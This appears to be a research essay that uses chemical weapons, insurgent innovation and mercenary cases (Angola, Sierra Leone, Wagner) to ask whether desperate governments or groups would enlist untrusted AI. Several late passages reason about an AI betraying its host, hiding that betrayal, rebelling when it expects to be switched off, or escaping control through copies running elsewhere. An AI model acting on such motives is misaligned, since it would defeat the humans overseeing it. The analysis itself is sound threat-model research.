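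In September 2026 American newspapers described a dossier that appears to show Sudan's army making and storing chlorine weapons. Security officials from an unnamed Middle Eastern country supplied it, according to Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026). An expert quoted in RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) called the indicators strong but said images alone could not settle the matter. Sudan denies the allegations, and its own committee says it found no evidence, according to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026).

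Even if the allegations are true, the army's motive remains unclear. Aletihad's *‘They drank the gas’* (2026), summarising the New York Times, says the army used chlorine as it struggled to hold its positions. But ARPS Media's *A new investigation links Sudan Army to Chlorine chemical attacks* says the two attacks that France 24 documented, on 5 and 13 September 2024, came when the army was trying to retake ground. Aletihad is an Abu Dhabi newspaper, and the United Arab Emirates is accused of arming the army's enemies, which it denies.

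Russia's reported use of chemical weapons in Ukraine suggests that a government can break the ban without any threat of collapse. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, and of using riot-control agents as a weapon of war, which the convention also forbids. It thought the aim was probably to force soldiers out of fortified positions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, later found a riot-control agent in samples from the front but did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in July 2025 that Russian use was growing. Russia denies all of this. If the reports are right, its army has routinely used gas to support a slow offensive.

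### Germany and Iraq hold back

Germany's nerve agents, tabun and sarin, were deadlier than anything the Allies had. After the defeat at Stalingrad, Speer took Otto Ambros, a chemist who oversaw poison gas at the company IG Farben, to see Hitler. According to HistoryNet, Hitler believed Germany had a monopoly on tabun, and Ambros disagreed. In Nuremberg testimony reproduced by the history website PHDN, Ambros said that some people around Hitler wanted gas warfare, and that he and Speer resisted when they raised it again in August 1944. Ambros was on trial and Speer wrote his memoirs after 20 years in prison, so both had reason to present themselves as having urged restraint.

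Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation for why Germany did not use gas in 1943 and 1944. Legro (2000) finds that it significantly influenced at least the armed forces, though he also mentions shortages of raw materials and the early success of conventional attacks. By 1944 Allied bombers could reach any German city, while Germany had few bombers left. Churchill's wish to drop gas on German cities that summer suggests the fear was realistic.

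The mistaken belief that the Allies also had nerve agents strengthened this fear. The National Interest's *Chemical Weapons* argues that the Germans did not know how far ahead they were. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* attributes a more dramatic version to the chemist Frank Dinan, in which a scientist close to Hitler exaggerated the Allies' ability to hit back. Ambros's account supports the claim that Hitler heard such a warning, but not that anyone invented it to stop him.

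Poor defences probably mattered too. According to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said at Nuremberg that the army's dependence on horses was an obstacle, since gas would have crippled its transport. There is much less evidence that moral reluctance held officers back. Legro writes that neither the army nor its chemists had qualms about adding gas to the arsenal, and the same regime murdered millions of people with gas.

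None of these explanations fully accounts for the last months of the war. By 1945 Hitler showed little concern for German civilians, so the threat of more bombing should have meant little to him. He may have held back because gas could no longer save him, or because the people who would have had to use it still hoped to survive. The weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), still called Germany's restraint "a real mystery".

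Iraq surprised its enemies in the same way when it did not use gas against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait in 1991, though it had often used gas against Iran. "I don't know the answer but thank God they didn't," the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Poison Gas* (1991).

A month before he invaded Kuwait, Saddam told advisers that the Americans, the British or Israel would use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard". He added that he would then have to use his chemical and biological weapons, according to The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* (2017). He seems to have been holding his chemical weapons in reserve until his own survival was at stake.

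Captured Iraqi records have weakened the simple version of the deterrence argument. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concludes that American and Israeli threats played only a minimal part in Iraq's decision not to use chemical weapons on Israel. An analysis by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that Saddam already believed Washington wanted to overthrow him, so a threat to overthrow him gave him little new reason for restraint. It also argues that technical problems probably explain little, since the official in charge told Saddam in January 1991 that the weapons were ready.

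Saddam most likely refrained from using gas against the coalition because he was not yet facing ruin. The coalition's stated aim was to free Kuwait, so he could end the war by leaving. The coalition also stopped its ground offensive after 100 hours, without marching on Baghdad. Using gas would have risked retaliation from an enemy that could destroy him, and coalition troops had masks and protective suits, which reduced the benefit. Days later, rebellions broke out across much of Iraq and threatened to bring him down. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that his forces then used sarin against rebels in the south, who could not retaliate.

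Assad's fall in December 2024 is another apparent case of restraint. Entous reported in *US spy agencies monitor chemical weapons storage sites, fearing use in Syria* that, as rebels approached Damascus, American intelligence agencies feared a last-ditch chemical attack and believed Assad still had sarin. He fled to Moscow on 8 December, and there is no confirmed report of such an attack. In 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions. The army had collapsed in less than two weeks, many soldiers would not fight, and Assad had somewhere to go. Any of these could explain why he did not use the weapons.

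### Retaliation predicts use better than desperation

| Case | Position of the side with gas | Severe retaliation likely? | Gas used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–86 | Under invasion | No | Yes |
| Iraq against Iran and the Kurds, 1988 | Winning | No | Yes |
| Syria, 2014–15 | Losing ground | No | Yes |
| Syria, 2018 | Winning | Limited air strikes | Yes |
| Sudan, 2024 | Under heavy pressure | No | Probably |
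| Russia in Ukraine | Secure | No | Reportedly |
| Germany, 1944–45 | Facing ruin | Yes | No |
| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | Losing, but able to withdraw | Yes | No |
| Iraq against rebels, 1991 | Facing ruin | No | Yes |
| Syria, December 2024 | Facing ruin | Uncertain | No sign of it |

Whether they were winning or losing, these governments used gas when their victims could not hit back hard. Fear of defeat sometimes seems to have influenced when they started. A War on the Rocks article about Rhodesia, whose white-minority government used chemical and biological agents against insurgents in the 1970s, argues that regimes fighting for survival find such weapons more attractive despite the norms against them. But all the governments in the table already had the weapon when they decided whether to use it, and those that used it saw some military benefit. The cases are too few and too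 famous for a statistical test. They leave out losing governments that had gas and never seriously considered using it, and armed groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

In most of these cases, using gas was also not much of a gamble. Iraq and Syria suffered little for it and gained a small but useful effect, so their conduct shows a willingness to break rules more than to accept terrible odds. Only Germany clearly faced both ruin and severe retaliation, and it chose not to use gas. That counts against the idea that leaders facing ruin will try anything, though a leader who believed gas could not save him had no reason to gamble on it.

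### Would the same limits hold for AI?

No treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention currently forbids governments to enlist an untrusted AI, so a desperate leader would not have to break a ban. If states agreed to such a treaty, it would share a weakness that chlorine exposed in the ban on chemical weapons. Syria surrendered its declared stocks but kept using gas, because it still had chlorine, an ordinary civilian chemical. AI systems also have many ordinary uses, so a government could keep a capable model for its hospitals or tax office and later connect it to its weapons.

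Untrusted AI might bring a larger military benefit than gas, which rarely moved a front line in Syria. If an AI could find weak points in the enemy's networks or plan a better defence, leaders would have a stronger reason to use it than Assad had to use chlorine. But an AI might also betray them, which gas cannot do, and that risk might deter some leaders even if no foreign government ever found out.

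Retaliation is much less likely to restrain governments that enlist untrusted AI, because others may not know there is anything to punish. Gas leaves sick people and contaminated soil, yet governments still dispute who used it years later. In 2014 the OPCW certified the destruction of Syria's declared stocks, but *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that a cache found in 2026 included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. An expert told The National (2026) that the OPCW cannot investigate in Sudan without a mandate from member states. A government that enlists an AI might leave no visible trace outside its own data centres. Its enemy might notice only that the government's attacks had improved, which new officers or foreign advisers could also explain.

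A desperate leader might instead announce that he has enlisted an AI, hoping to frighten the enemy into a settlement, as a losing power might make nuclear threats. Outsiders could then threaten to cut off his electricity or bomb his data centres. But these threats would do little to deter someone who expects to lose everything, and deterrence worked best on Germany while it still had cities and an army to protect.

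Retaliation in kind would also work differently. A country that answers gas with gas harms the side that used it first, and that prospect helped restrain Germany. If a country responded to an enemy's enlisted AI by enlisting its own, it might gain an advantage in the war, but it would also risk being betrayed by that AI, and both governments would then depend on systems they cannot check.

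## Insurgents and terrorist groups under military pressure

Armed groups usually have fewer fighters and less money than the governments they oppose, and many spend years close to defeat. Research on how they respond to pressure suggests that most turn to cheaper methods they already know, and that the few that develop something new usually started before the pressure became severe. These findings count against the idea that facing ruin makes people try untested methods.

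### Why losing rebels fight on

*Rebel Tactics* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2013) models rebel leaders who choose between open warfare, irregular methods such as terrorism and guerrilla attacks, and giving up. Before they choose, each citizen decides whether to join them. More people join when the group looks strong and when peaceful life offers little.

Let k be the group's strength relative to the government and λ the share of the population that joins. The leaders' gains are then:

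- open warfare: k × a × λ
- irregular methods: k × (b × λ + t)

Here a and b measure how much open warfare and irregular methods, respectively, benefit from recruits, and t is what the leaders can achieve through irregular methods with no recruits. Bueno de Mesquita assumes that t is above zero, so irregular methods are better when nobody joins, and that a is larger than b + t, so open warfare is better when everybody joins. The leaders switch to irregular methods when λ falls below t/(a − b). With invented values of a = 1, b = 0.4 and t = 0.3, this happens when fewer than half the population join. If k is 1 and 80% join, open warfare is worth 0.80 and irregular methods 0.62. If 20% join, open warfare is worth 0.20 and irregular methods 0.38.

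A government victory makes the rebels look weak, so fewer people join and the leaders turn to bombs and ambushes. More terrorism can therefore be a sign that the government is winning. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this explains the 2010 suicide bombings on the Moscow subway, which came after Russia had weakened the rebels in Chechnya.

After a heavier defeat the leaders may give up, but they hold on for longer than their short-term interest warrants, because giving up is permanent in the model, while a group that survives can benefit from a lucky turn or quit later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two periods are left, that quitting is worth 0.35 in each, and that attacks without recruits are worth 0.30. If the group's strength will stay the same, fighting now and quitting later is worth 0.65, less than the 0.70 from quitting at once. Now suppose its strength is equally likely to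 double or collapse. If it doubles, attacks will be worth 0.60, and if it collapses, the leaders can still quit for 0.35, so the second period is worth 0.475 on average. Fighting on is then worth 0.30 + 0.475 = 0.775, so they fight. The war is more volatile in the second case, but the group's expected strength is the same in both.

Bueno de Mesquita calls this gambling for resurrection, although his rebels cannot win outright and have no voters to satisfy, unlike the leaders in Downs and Rocke's analysis. Their gamble is milder than Germany's in 1917, because they accept a small loss now and can stop if their luck worsens. Volatility attracts rebel leaders only because they can quit, and an AI that betrayed them could take that option away. However, an AI that did the work of missing recruits would raise t, so a group that had lost its followers would gain the most from it.

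### Old methods and new ones

The rebels in this model choose between methods that already exist, so we cannot use it to learn whether pressure leads to new technology. One of Bueno de Mesquita's examples suggests that it doesn't always. After the Irish Republican Army (IRA) lost the Irish civil war in 1923, along with much of its public support, its remaining members turned increasingly to guerrilla tactics and assassinations, both of which the IRA had used against the British only a few years earlier.

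*Tactical Diversity in Militant Violence* (2017) argues that armed groups respond to repression and to competition from rival groups by widening their range of tactics to survive and stay relevant. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Diversification of Militant Violence* (2016), a summary of findings from two databases, reports that groups facing more repression or more rivals use more varied tactics. It explains that other groups keep to familiar tactics because a new one distracts them from what they do well and failed missions get their members killed or captured, so the risk is worth taking only under pressure.

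This fits the idea that losing sides accept more risk, but it is weaker evidence that they adopt new technology. A group that adds kidnapping to bombing diversifies its tactics without using any new technology. Governments may also crack down hardest on groups that already use varied tactics, in which case the causation would partly run the other way.

Terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik finds that terrorists have little interest in unfamiliar technology. According to *Terrorist Innovation* (Dolnik, 2016), they emulate and adapt, and the technologies they use are never completely new. His earlier book, *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dolnik, 2007), examined four organisations, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which went much further than most groups in pursuing exotic weapons.

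### Aum Shinrikyo and the police raid

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Newspapers had been linking the cult to crimes since January, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected the police to raid it. According to The Japan Times' *Tokyo subway gas attack* (2004), the court that convicted him found that he and his aides had planned the attack two days earlier, believing it would thwart the raids.

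Asahara had good reason to think he was facing ruin. His followers had murdered a lawyer, the lawyer's wife and their one-year-old son in 1989, and had killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. The subway attack did not save him. Police began raiding the cult's buildings across the country two days later, according to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1995). A court sentenced him to death in 2004.

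Fear of the police explains when Aum attacked much better than it explains why Aum had sarin. The cult had started work on sarin in 1993, and its first attempts at biological weapons went back to 1990. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces its turn to mass violence to its humiliation in that year's parliamentary election, on which it had spent millions of dollars. Bleek also describes how police arrested three of the cult's leaders in autumn 1990 for fraud over a land purchase, not knowing that Aum was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities. It restarted the biological work in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim rather than in response to any outside event. So the threat of a raid led Aum to give up its weapons when they were unfinished, but to attack once it had one that worked.

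The biological programme failed despite the money. Aum brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin, and sprayed large amounts of it around Tokyo without harming anyone. One member fell into a fermenting tank and did not become ill. Secrecy contributed to the failure. Members dug up soil to find bacteria, apparently because investigators could have traced an order from an ordinary laboratory collection. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on key insiders for its account of these difficulties.

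### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, offers a better test because it kept developing a weapon while a powerful coalition closed in on it. In October 2016, as Iraqi forces began their assault on Mosul, a bomb hidden in one of the group's drones killed two Kurdish soldiers. By spring 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). The drones were shop-bought quadcopters fitted with a plastic tube and a small motor that released a grenade. They killed just over a dozen people, but the head of American special operations recalled a day when about 70 of them nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

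The group had begun preparing long before March 2017, when a coalition spokesman gave the obvious explanation, desperation. It was buying drone parts by October 2014, and in 2015 fighters in Mosul filled in mission forms with boxes for "bombing" and "explosive plane". Rassler calls the group's control of territory "a critical enabling factor", because it provided factories, explosives and time. The group's weapons production had written specifications and inspectors, and the group bought drones and related parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Front companies belonging to two Bangladeshi brothers handled some of the orders.

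As Islamic State lost territory, it needed new weapons more than ever but was less able to make them. It lost most of its drones, and only seven drone sightings were reported in September 2017, after Mosul fell that summer. Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017) reports that the group appears to have abandoned chemical weapons production after losing Mosul, though American intelligence believed it had set up a new cell in the Euphrates valley. The Times of Israel's *IS chemical weapons capability degraded, analysts say* (2017) cites a count by the analysts IHS Markit of one alleged chemical attack in Syria in the year to date, compared with 13 in the previous six months.

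### Safe havens, money and teachers

| Group and method | When the work began | What pressure did |
|---|---|---|
| IRA, 1920s | No new technology | Pushed it towards ambushes and assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin | 1993, two years before the raids | Hastened the attack |
| Islamic State, drones | 2014, while it held cities | Attacks peaked at Mosul, then collapsed |
| Islamic State, chemical weapons | By 2015, while it held cities | Production apparently stopped |
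| Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, drones | 2023, in decline | Prompted it to copy a proven weapon |

Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, lists adversity among the drivers of innovation, along with territory, money, technical skill and a leader who wants the technology. He considers knowledge transfer the most important external factor. He reports that the drone unit of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that took Damascus in 2024, spent more than ten years on research and training. In late 2024 Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its West African branch to use drones.

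Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula is the best example of a declining group turning to technology. Its leader, Khaled Batarfi, adopted drones in mid-2023 to improve the group's image and help it survive. But the group was copying a method that Islamic State had proved years before, and it got the drones with help from Ansar Allah, the Houthi movement in Yemen, whose ideology it opposes.

These cases suggest that a safe haven and money predict whether a group can develop a new weapon, while pressure affects when it uses one and whether it will adopt one that others developed. But these are all famous cases of innovation, so they don't show how many groups had territory and money and never tried anything new. The dissertation *Membership Diversity and Tactical Adaptation within Violent Non-State Organizations* argues that a varied membership makes a group better at adapting. If so, a hunted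 group that recruits only people it already trusts may become less inventive as its need to adapt grows.

### Giving an AI control

There is little public evidence of armed groups using AI for anything beyond propaganda and translation, and no well-documented case of one giving an AI system authority over its fighters or money. According to Dass, Islamic State's workshops experimented with self-driving car bombs, but such a vehicle is destroyed in the attack and so cannot keep any power it was given.

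Ideology is unlikely to keep jihadist groups from using AI. ICSR's *Understanding Salafi‑Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (2021) explains that they treat material progress as neutral, so a phone belongs to no particular civilisation, unlike a crucifix, which expresses a view of life. An AI that gives opinions and makes decisions might be harder to classify, but Dass notes that doctrine tends to bend once a technology has proved useful.

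The groups also have a motive to enlist AI, because they lose recruits and experts faster than they can replace them, and an AI could supply both labour and advice. Islamic State has already asked engineers and scientists for help over Telegram. However, a group that only asks an AI questions and has its own people carry out the work has not enlisted the AI, though this may still be dangerous for the group's victims.

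An AI that directed operations would need information about who a group's members are, where they hide and how the money moves. Clandestine groups protect themselves by not collecting such information in one place. In Aum, for example, about a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing the facilities' purpose. A company that runs an AI on its own computers can see what users ask and cut them off. An open-weight model on the group's own machines would avoid this, but enemy soldiers might capture the machines.

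A hunted leader is also likely to worry more about an AI that secretly works for his enemies, who may well have built it, than about a misaligned one. In the earlier model, that would be betrayal before victory, which deters even a leader who has nothing to lose afterwards. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch accepted drones from an ideological opponent, but its own operators flew them.

Time is a further obstacle. Islamic State planned its drone campaign for at least a year, and Aum took about as long to go from starting work on sarin to killing people with it. A finished AI model would save that time, but a group on the run might still be unable to connect it to scattered weapons and couriers. A group with territory would have the time and the machines but would also be in less danger.

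The risk of betrayal would not deter an apocalyptic group in the same way. Asahara came to believe that his cult should hasten the end of the world, which he expected only its members to survive. A leader like that might see an AI escaping everyone's control as a success, so he could enlist one whether he was winning or losing.

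## Besieged governments that hired private armies

A government that hires a private military company (a firm that sells soldiers, training and weapons for profit) gives military power to people with their own aims. Unlike a rocket or a gas shell, these people can change sides and could use that power against their client. This makes such contracts the closest human parallel to enlisting an untrusted AI.

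### Executive Outcomes in Angola

In 1993 the Angolan government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company whose men had mostly served in the apartheid government's special forces. Many had fought in Angola against the Angolan government in the 1980s, alongside Jonas Savimbi's rebel movement, UNITA.

UNITA returned to war after losing the elections of September 1992. By the end of January 1993 the United Nations estimated that it held 105 of the country's 164 municipalities, according to Cleary's *Angola*. The company's first job was to retake Soyo, an oil centre on the coast. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that fewer than 100 men retook the town, that UNITA recaptured it after they left, and that the government then asked for a larger force and offered oil concessions in return. In September 1993 the company signed a one-year contract worth $40 million to train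 5,000 soldiers and 30 pilots and to direct operations at the front. A business partner of the company also received diamond concessions.

About 500 of its men went to Angola, where they both trained soldiers and fought. With their help and about $2 billion of new weapons, the army retook most of the cities it had lost, and in November 1994 the two sides signed a peace agreement.

The government was losing when it signed the contract, but it was not clearly facing ruin. It held the capital, sold about 500,000 barrels of oil a day and had full diplomatic recognition. Savimbi had proposed a ceasefire on 11 August, a month before the contract, and declared one unilaterally from 20 September. Cleary argues that the government refused it because the company and the new weapons gave it hope of victory, and that the extra fighting killed perhaps 200,000 people in a year. Howe and Urell (1998), in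 *African Security in the Post Cold War Era*, write that the company and the army forced Savimbi to accept a ceasefire. Cleary's account is sympathetic to UNITA, but the dates support him on who first offered a ceasefire. Angola's leaders seem to have hired foreign soldiers to avoid a compromise, which is a weaker motive than fear of destruction.

The company left in January 1996, after President Bill Clinton pressed Angola's president, José Eduardo dos Santos, to send it home. Its officers boasted privately that enough men had stayed behind for essential tasks. The war resumed in 1998 and ended only after the army killed Savimbi in 2002.

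### Sierra Leone hires, and then stops paying

Valentine Strasser, a young captain who had seized power in Sierra Leone in 1992, was in much worse trouble. By early 1995, rebels of the Revolutionary United Front had shut down the mines that earned most of the country's foreign currency. His own soldiers were looting villages and sometimes working with the rebels. He first hired a firm of former Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who had served in the British army, but the rebels killed its commander and it soon left. When he turned to Executive Outcomes, the rebels were less than 20 miles from the capital, Freetown, according to Africa Confidential. The company could reportedly deploy a battalion within two weeks, a great advantage for a government that might soon fall.

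According to Douglas's *Fighting for diamonds*, the company would supply 150 to 200 soldiers with helicopters for $2 million a month. The government had no cash, so it promised half the tax from a titanium mine that was not yet working. Branch Energy, the mining firm that had introduced the company to Strasser, negotiated a 25-year diamond lease at about the same time, though Douglas says a formal link between the two deals is hard to prove.

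The first 50 men arrived in May 1995. The government troops they trained and led broke the siege of Freetown in ten days and took the diamond fields around Koindu soon afterwards. O'Loughlin (1995), in *SA mercenaries conquer Africa*, reported that the government's fortunes had changed just as the South Africans arrived. The company depended heavily on the Kamajors, a militia of local hunters who knew the forest and hated the rebels.

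This success did not keep Strasser in power. In January 1996 his deputy, Julius Maada Bio, overthrew and exiled him, and Douglas records no attempt by the company to prevent it. The company had contracted with the government, and it went on working for Bio and then for Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, who won the elections that spring. A hired force can be loyal to a government without protecting the leader who signed the contract, which is a serious drawback for a leader gambling to save his own position.

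Kabbah cut the monthly fee several times, and the company kept working. By its own final calculation, it received $15.7 million of the $35.3 million it was owed. The rebels made its departure a condition of the peace agreement of November 1996, and it left in January 1997. According to Mail & Guardian, Kabbah did not accept the company's proposal for a 500-man guard force and a small intelligence unit to warn him of plots, perhaps because he could not afford them or because he trusted the Nigerian troops in Freetown. Soldiers overthrew him on 25 May and invited the rebels into government. The army resented Kabbah's plan to halve its strength and his reliance on the Kamajors, whom the company had helped to train. The hired force had therefore strengthened the government against the rebels but worsened its relations with its own army.

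From exile in Guinea, Kabbah turned to Sandline International, a British company with close links to Executive Outcomes. A businessman wanted for embezzlement in Thailand agreed to pay $5 million for the operation in return for diamond concessions. Sandline helped with planning and air support, but Nigerian troops did most of the work of retaking Freetown in February 1998. Sandline's shipment of weapons arrived after the city had fallen, and the Nigerians impounded it. Kabbah returned to office in March, and rebels fought their way into the capital again the following January.

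### An army that refused

Papua New Guinea's prime minister, Julius Chan, had promised to end a separatist rebellion on the island of Bougainville before the 1997 election. He turned to Sandline after an offensive by the army's commander, Jerry Singirok, failed, according to Devpolicy's *A matter of conscience* (2023), a review of Singirok's memoir. The two sides signed a secret contract on 31 January 1997. The price was $36 million in two equal instalments, according to the Papua New Guinea Commission of Inquiry's *Initial report of the commission inquiry into transparency in government dealings*. In return, Sandline was to provide helicopter gunships, rockets and 70 men, many of them recruited in Africa, as WSWS (1998), a socialist news site, reported. Mail & Guardian's *Executive Outcomes sought payment in mine stakes* (1997) reported that Sandline also asked for a share in the island's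 huge copper mine once its men had recaptured it.

The men never fought on Bougainville. In March Singirok's soldiers detained them, and he demanded that Chan resign. Crowds supported the army, Chan stepped aside, and the government deported the mercenaries. An international tribunal still ordered the government to pay Sandline more than $30 million, according to The Independent. The government and the rebels reached a truce that October and a peace agreement in January 1998. Papua New Guinea reported the agreement to the United Nations in a letter that Ovia (1998) forwarded.

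Chan was gambling to win an election and did not face ruin, since a defeated prime minister could retire safely. The affair is therefore better evidence about who can stop such a gamble than about what leaders do when facing ruin. Howe and Urell note that Sierra Leone's army had also resented the expertise and high pay of Executive Outcomes, which supplied many of Sandline's men. But in Papua New Guinea the officers had enough men to arrest the newcomers, and 70 foreigners in a camp were an easy target.

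### Wagner and its successor

The Wagner Group was a Russian private army founded with the help of Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to President Vladimir Putin. Its men began arriving in the Central African Republic in 2018, when armed groups held most of the country and President Faustin-Archange Touadéra controlled little beyond the capital. He had already governed this way for two years, so his government was chronically weak more than close to defeat. Companies connected to Prigozhin gained rights to gold, diamonds and timber, and a Russian became the president's security adviser. When a rebel coalition advanced on the capital around the election of December 2020, Wagner and Rwandan troops drove it back. Touadéra abolished presidential term limits through a referendum in 2023 and won a third term at the end of 2025. The arrangement has worked for him, but it has given Russia considerable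 influence over his government.

Mali's military rulers, who had taken power in coups in 2020 and 2021, brought in Wagner at the end of 2021. Jihadists and other armed groups were strong in the north and centre, but the capital, Bamako, was not under siege. The junta had quarrelled with France, whose troops were leaving. The head of American forces in Africa put Wagner's price at about $10 million a month. Its men helped the army retake the northern town of Kidal in 2023. In July 2024, rebels ambushed a column near the Algerian border. Leaked Russian records list 70 Russians killed that day, according to RFI's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026).

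In June 2025 Wagner gave way in Mali to the Africa Corps, a force under Russia's defence ministry. JNIM, a group linked to al-Qaeda, has attacked fuel convoys to Bamako since September 2025. On 25 April 2026 JNIM and Tuareg separatists attacked across the country and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, a central figure in the alliance with Russia. The Russians withdrew from Kidal. According to The Insider's *Джихадисты объявили об осаде столицы Мали Бамако*, Moscow said the Malian government had decided on the withdrawal and claimed that Russian forces had prevented a coup. Fair Observer's *Attacks in Mali* (2026) reports that the Africa Corps had agreed with the rebels to leave safely. Both accounts may be true. If the Russians did make a separate deal with the rebels, it falls well short of betrayal in the sense used here, but a besieged government can lose a town through such a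 deal.

By autumn the junta was under much heavier pressure than when it signed the contract. In September jihadists struck a post on the edge of Bamako and a drone base at Sévaré, according to allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026). The Africa Corps was escorting fuel tankers to the capital, in exchange for mining concessions and gold-refining deals according to third-hand accounts in allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026). Malian and Russian troops retook Kidal on 6 October. Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* put the Russian force at about 2,500 men in November. Air strikes had risen from just under seven a week before the April offensive to nearly 16 afterwards, but rebels still held large areas. By then the junta's leader, Assimi Goïta, had dissolved political parties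 and extended his term to 2030 without an election, according to Fakti's *Troops from three countries conducted an operation against militants in northern Mali* (2026). He depended far more on the Russians than before and was more exposed if they left.

### When a hired force turned on its patron

On 23 June 2023 Prigozhin sent Wagner columns from the front in Ukraine back into Russia. They took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. The next day he called off the mutiny in return for safe passage to Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

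Putin had a large army, nuclear weapons and firm control of the police. He had relied on Wagner more heavily after setbacks in Ukraine, but neither he nor his government was about to fall. He said the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year before the mutiny. The clearest case in recent decades of a hired force turning on its patron therefore involved a powerful state that had let the force grow large on its own territory.

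Prigozhin mutinied shortly before a deadline for Wagner's men to sign contracts with the defence ministry, which would have ended his independence. Howe and Urell describe a similar case in Liberia. In the early 1990s ECOMOG, a Nigerian-led West African force, armed local factions to fight the rebel leader Charles Taylor, sparing its own troops. In April 1996, after ECOMOG had backed elections that these factions could not win, several of them attacked it, perhaps killing more than a hundred of its soldiers. In both cases the armed partner rebelled when its patron was about to make it unnecessary. An AI that expected its host to switch it off after the war would have the same motive to rebel, and might hide it better than Prigozhin, who had publicly insulted the defence minister for months.

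### What kept hired soldiers loyal

Executive Outcomes and Sandline never turned their weapons on the governments that hired them, and Wagner's men in Africa kept serving their clients during the group's mutiny in Russia. Howe and Urell cite a Human Rights Watch researcher who asked, about Executive Outcomes, who is in charge when a company has the guns and controls a country's main source of export revenue. They answer that the company left when its clients asked it to, and that Sierra Leone, after pressure from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, rejected its partner's bids for the state oil company and a contract to patrol the coast. Hired forces had several reasons to behave, and these would constrain an AI to different degrees.

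A private military company has to keep its client in power to collect its fee. Executive Outcomes kept working in Sierra Leone through seven months of unpaid bills, probably because leaving would have meant writing off the debt and endangering its partner's mines. Payment would bind an AI to a leader only while the leader could withhold it. A diamond lease is worth little once the government that granted it falls, but an AI might want processors abroad, which would keep their value after the leader fell.

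The soldiers had home states where police could arrest them, and they wanted to return to their homes and families there. Washington could put pressure on a client, and South Africa passed a law in 1998 restricting its citizens' military work abroad. An AI that runs on its owner's computers abroad has something like a home state, but a stolen or open-weight copy does not. The owner's control may not protect the client either. Russia replaced Wagner in Mali with a force under the defence ministry after a quarrel unrelated to Mali, and an AI's owner could similarly change its instructions without asking the government that depended on it.

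A force that gets its fuel from its client cannot fight that client for long. In September 2026 the Africa Corps asked Mali's government for a larger fuel allocation, according to Africa Intelligence's *Africa Corps letter calls on Assimi Goïta to provide greater resources* (2026). An AI needs electricity, cooling and many processors, usually in a few buildings that soldiers can surround. As long as it can run only there, control of these supplies is probably the strongest restraint a leader would have. That restraint weakens if copies are running elsewhere, and a leader under bombardment may not dare to cut power to the system that aims his air defences.

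Executive Outcomes had to protect its reputation to win its next contract, because a client that heard of a betrayal would have hired someone else. If one AI model served several governments, betraying the first would similarly warn the others, so an AI that still needed more governments to take it on would have a reason to wait. That reason would disappear once it expected to gain more from betrayal than from all the governments it could still serve. Reputation also deters betrayal only if people find out about it. Prigozhin's tanks were in plain view in Rostov, but a government might never learn that its AI had sent its plans to the enemy, and might blame a spy.

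Executive Outcomes had fewer than 200 men in Sierra Leone, far too few to hold the country against the army and the rebels, and Singirok's troops easily detained Sandline's 70. An AI starts with no soldiers, but it gains force with every drone or radio network that a losing leader hands over. The thousands of Angolans whom the South Africans trained remained Angolan soldiers under Angolan officers, but drones under an AI's control would have no competing loyalties.

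### Governments that did not hire

| Who signed | Company | Position at the time | What became of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dos Santos, Angola, 1993 | Executive Outcomes | Losing territory, ceasefire on offer | In office until 2017 |
| Strasser, Sierra Leone, 1995 | Executive Outcomes | Rebels close to the capital | His deputy overthrew him in 1996 |
| Chan, Papua New Guinea, 1997 | Sandline | Facing an election | Stepped aside, then lost his seat |
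| Kabbah, Sierra Leone, 1997 | Sandline | Already in exile | Back in office in 1998 |
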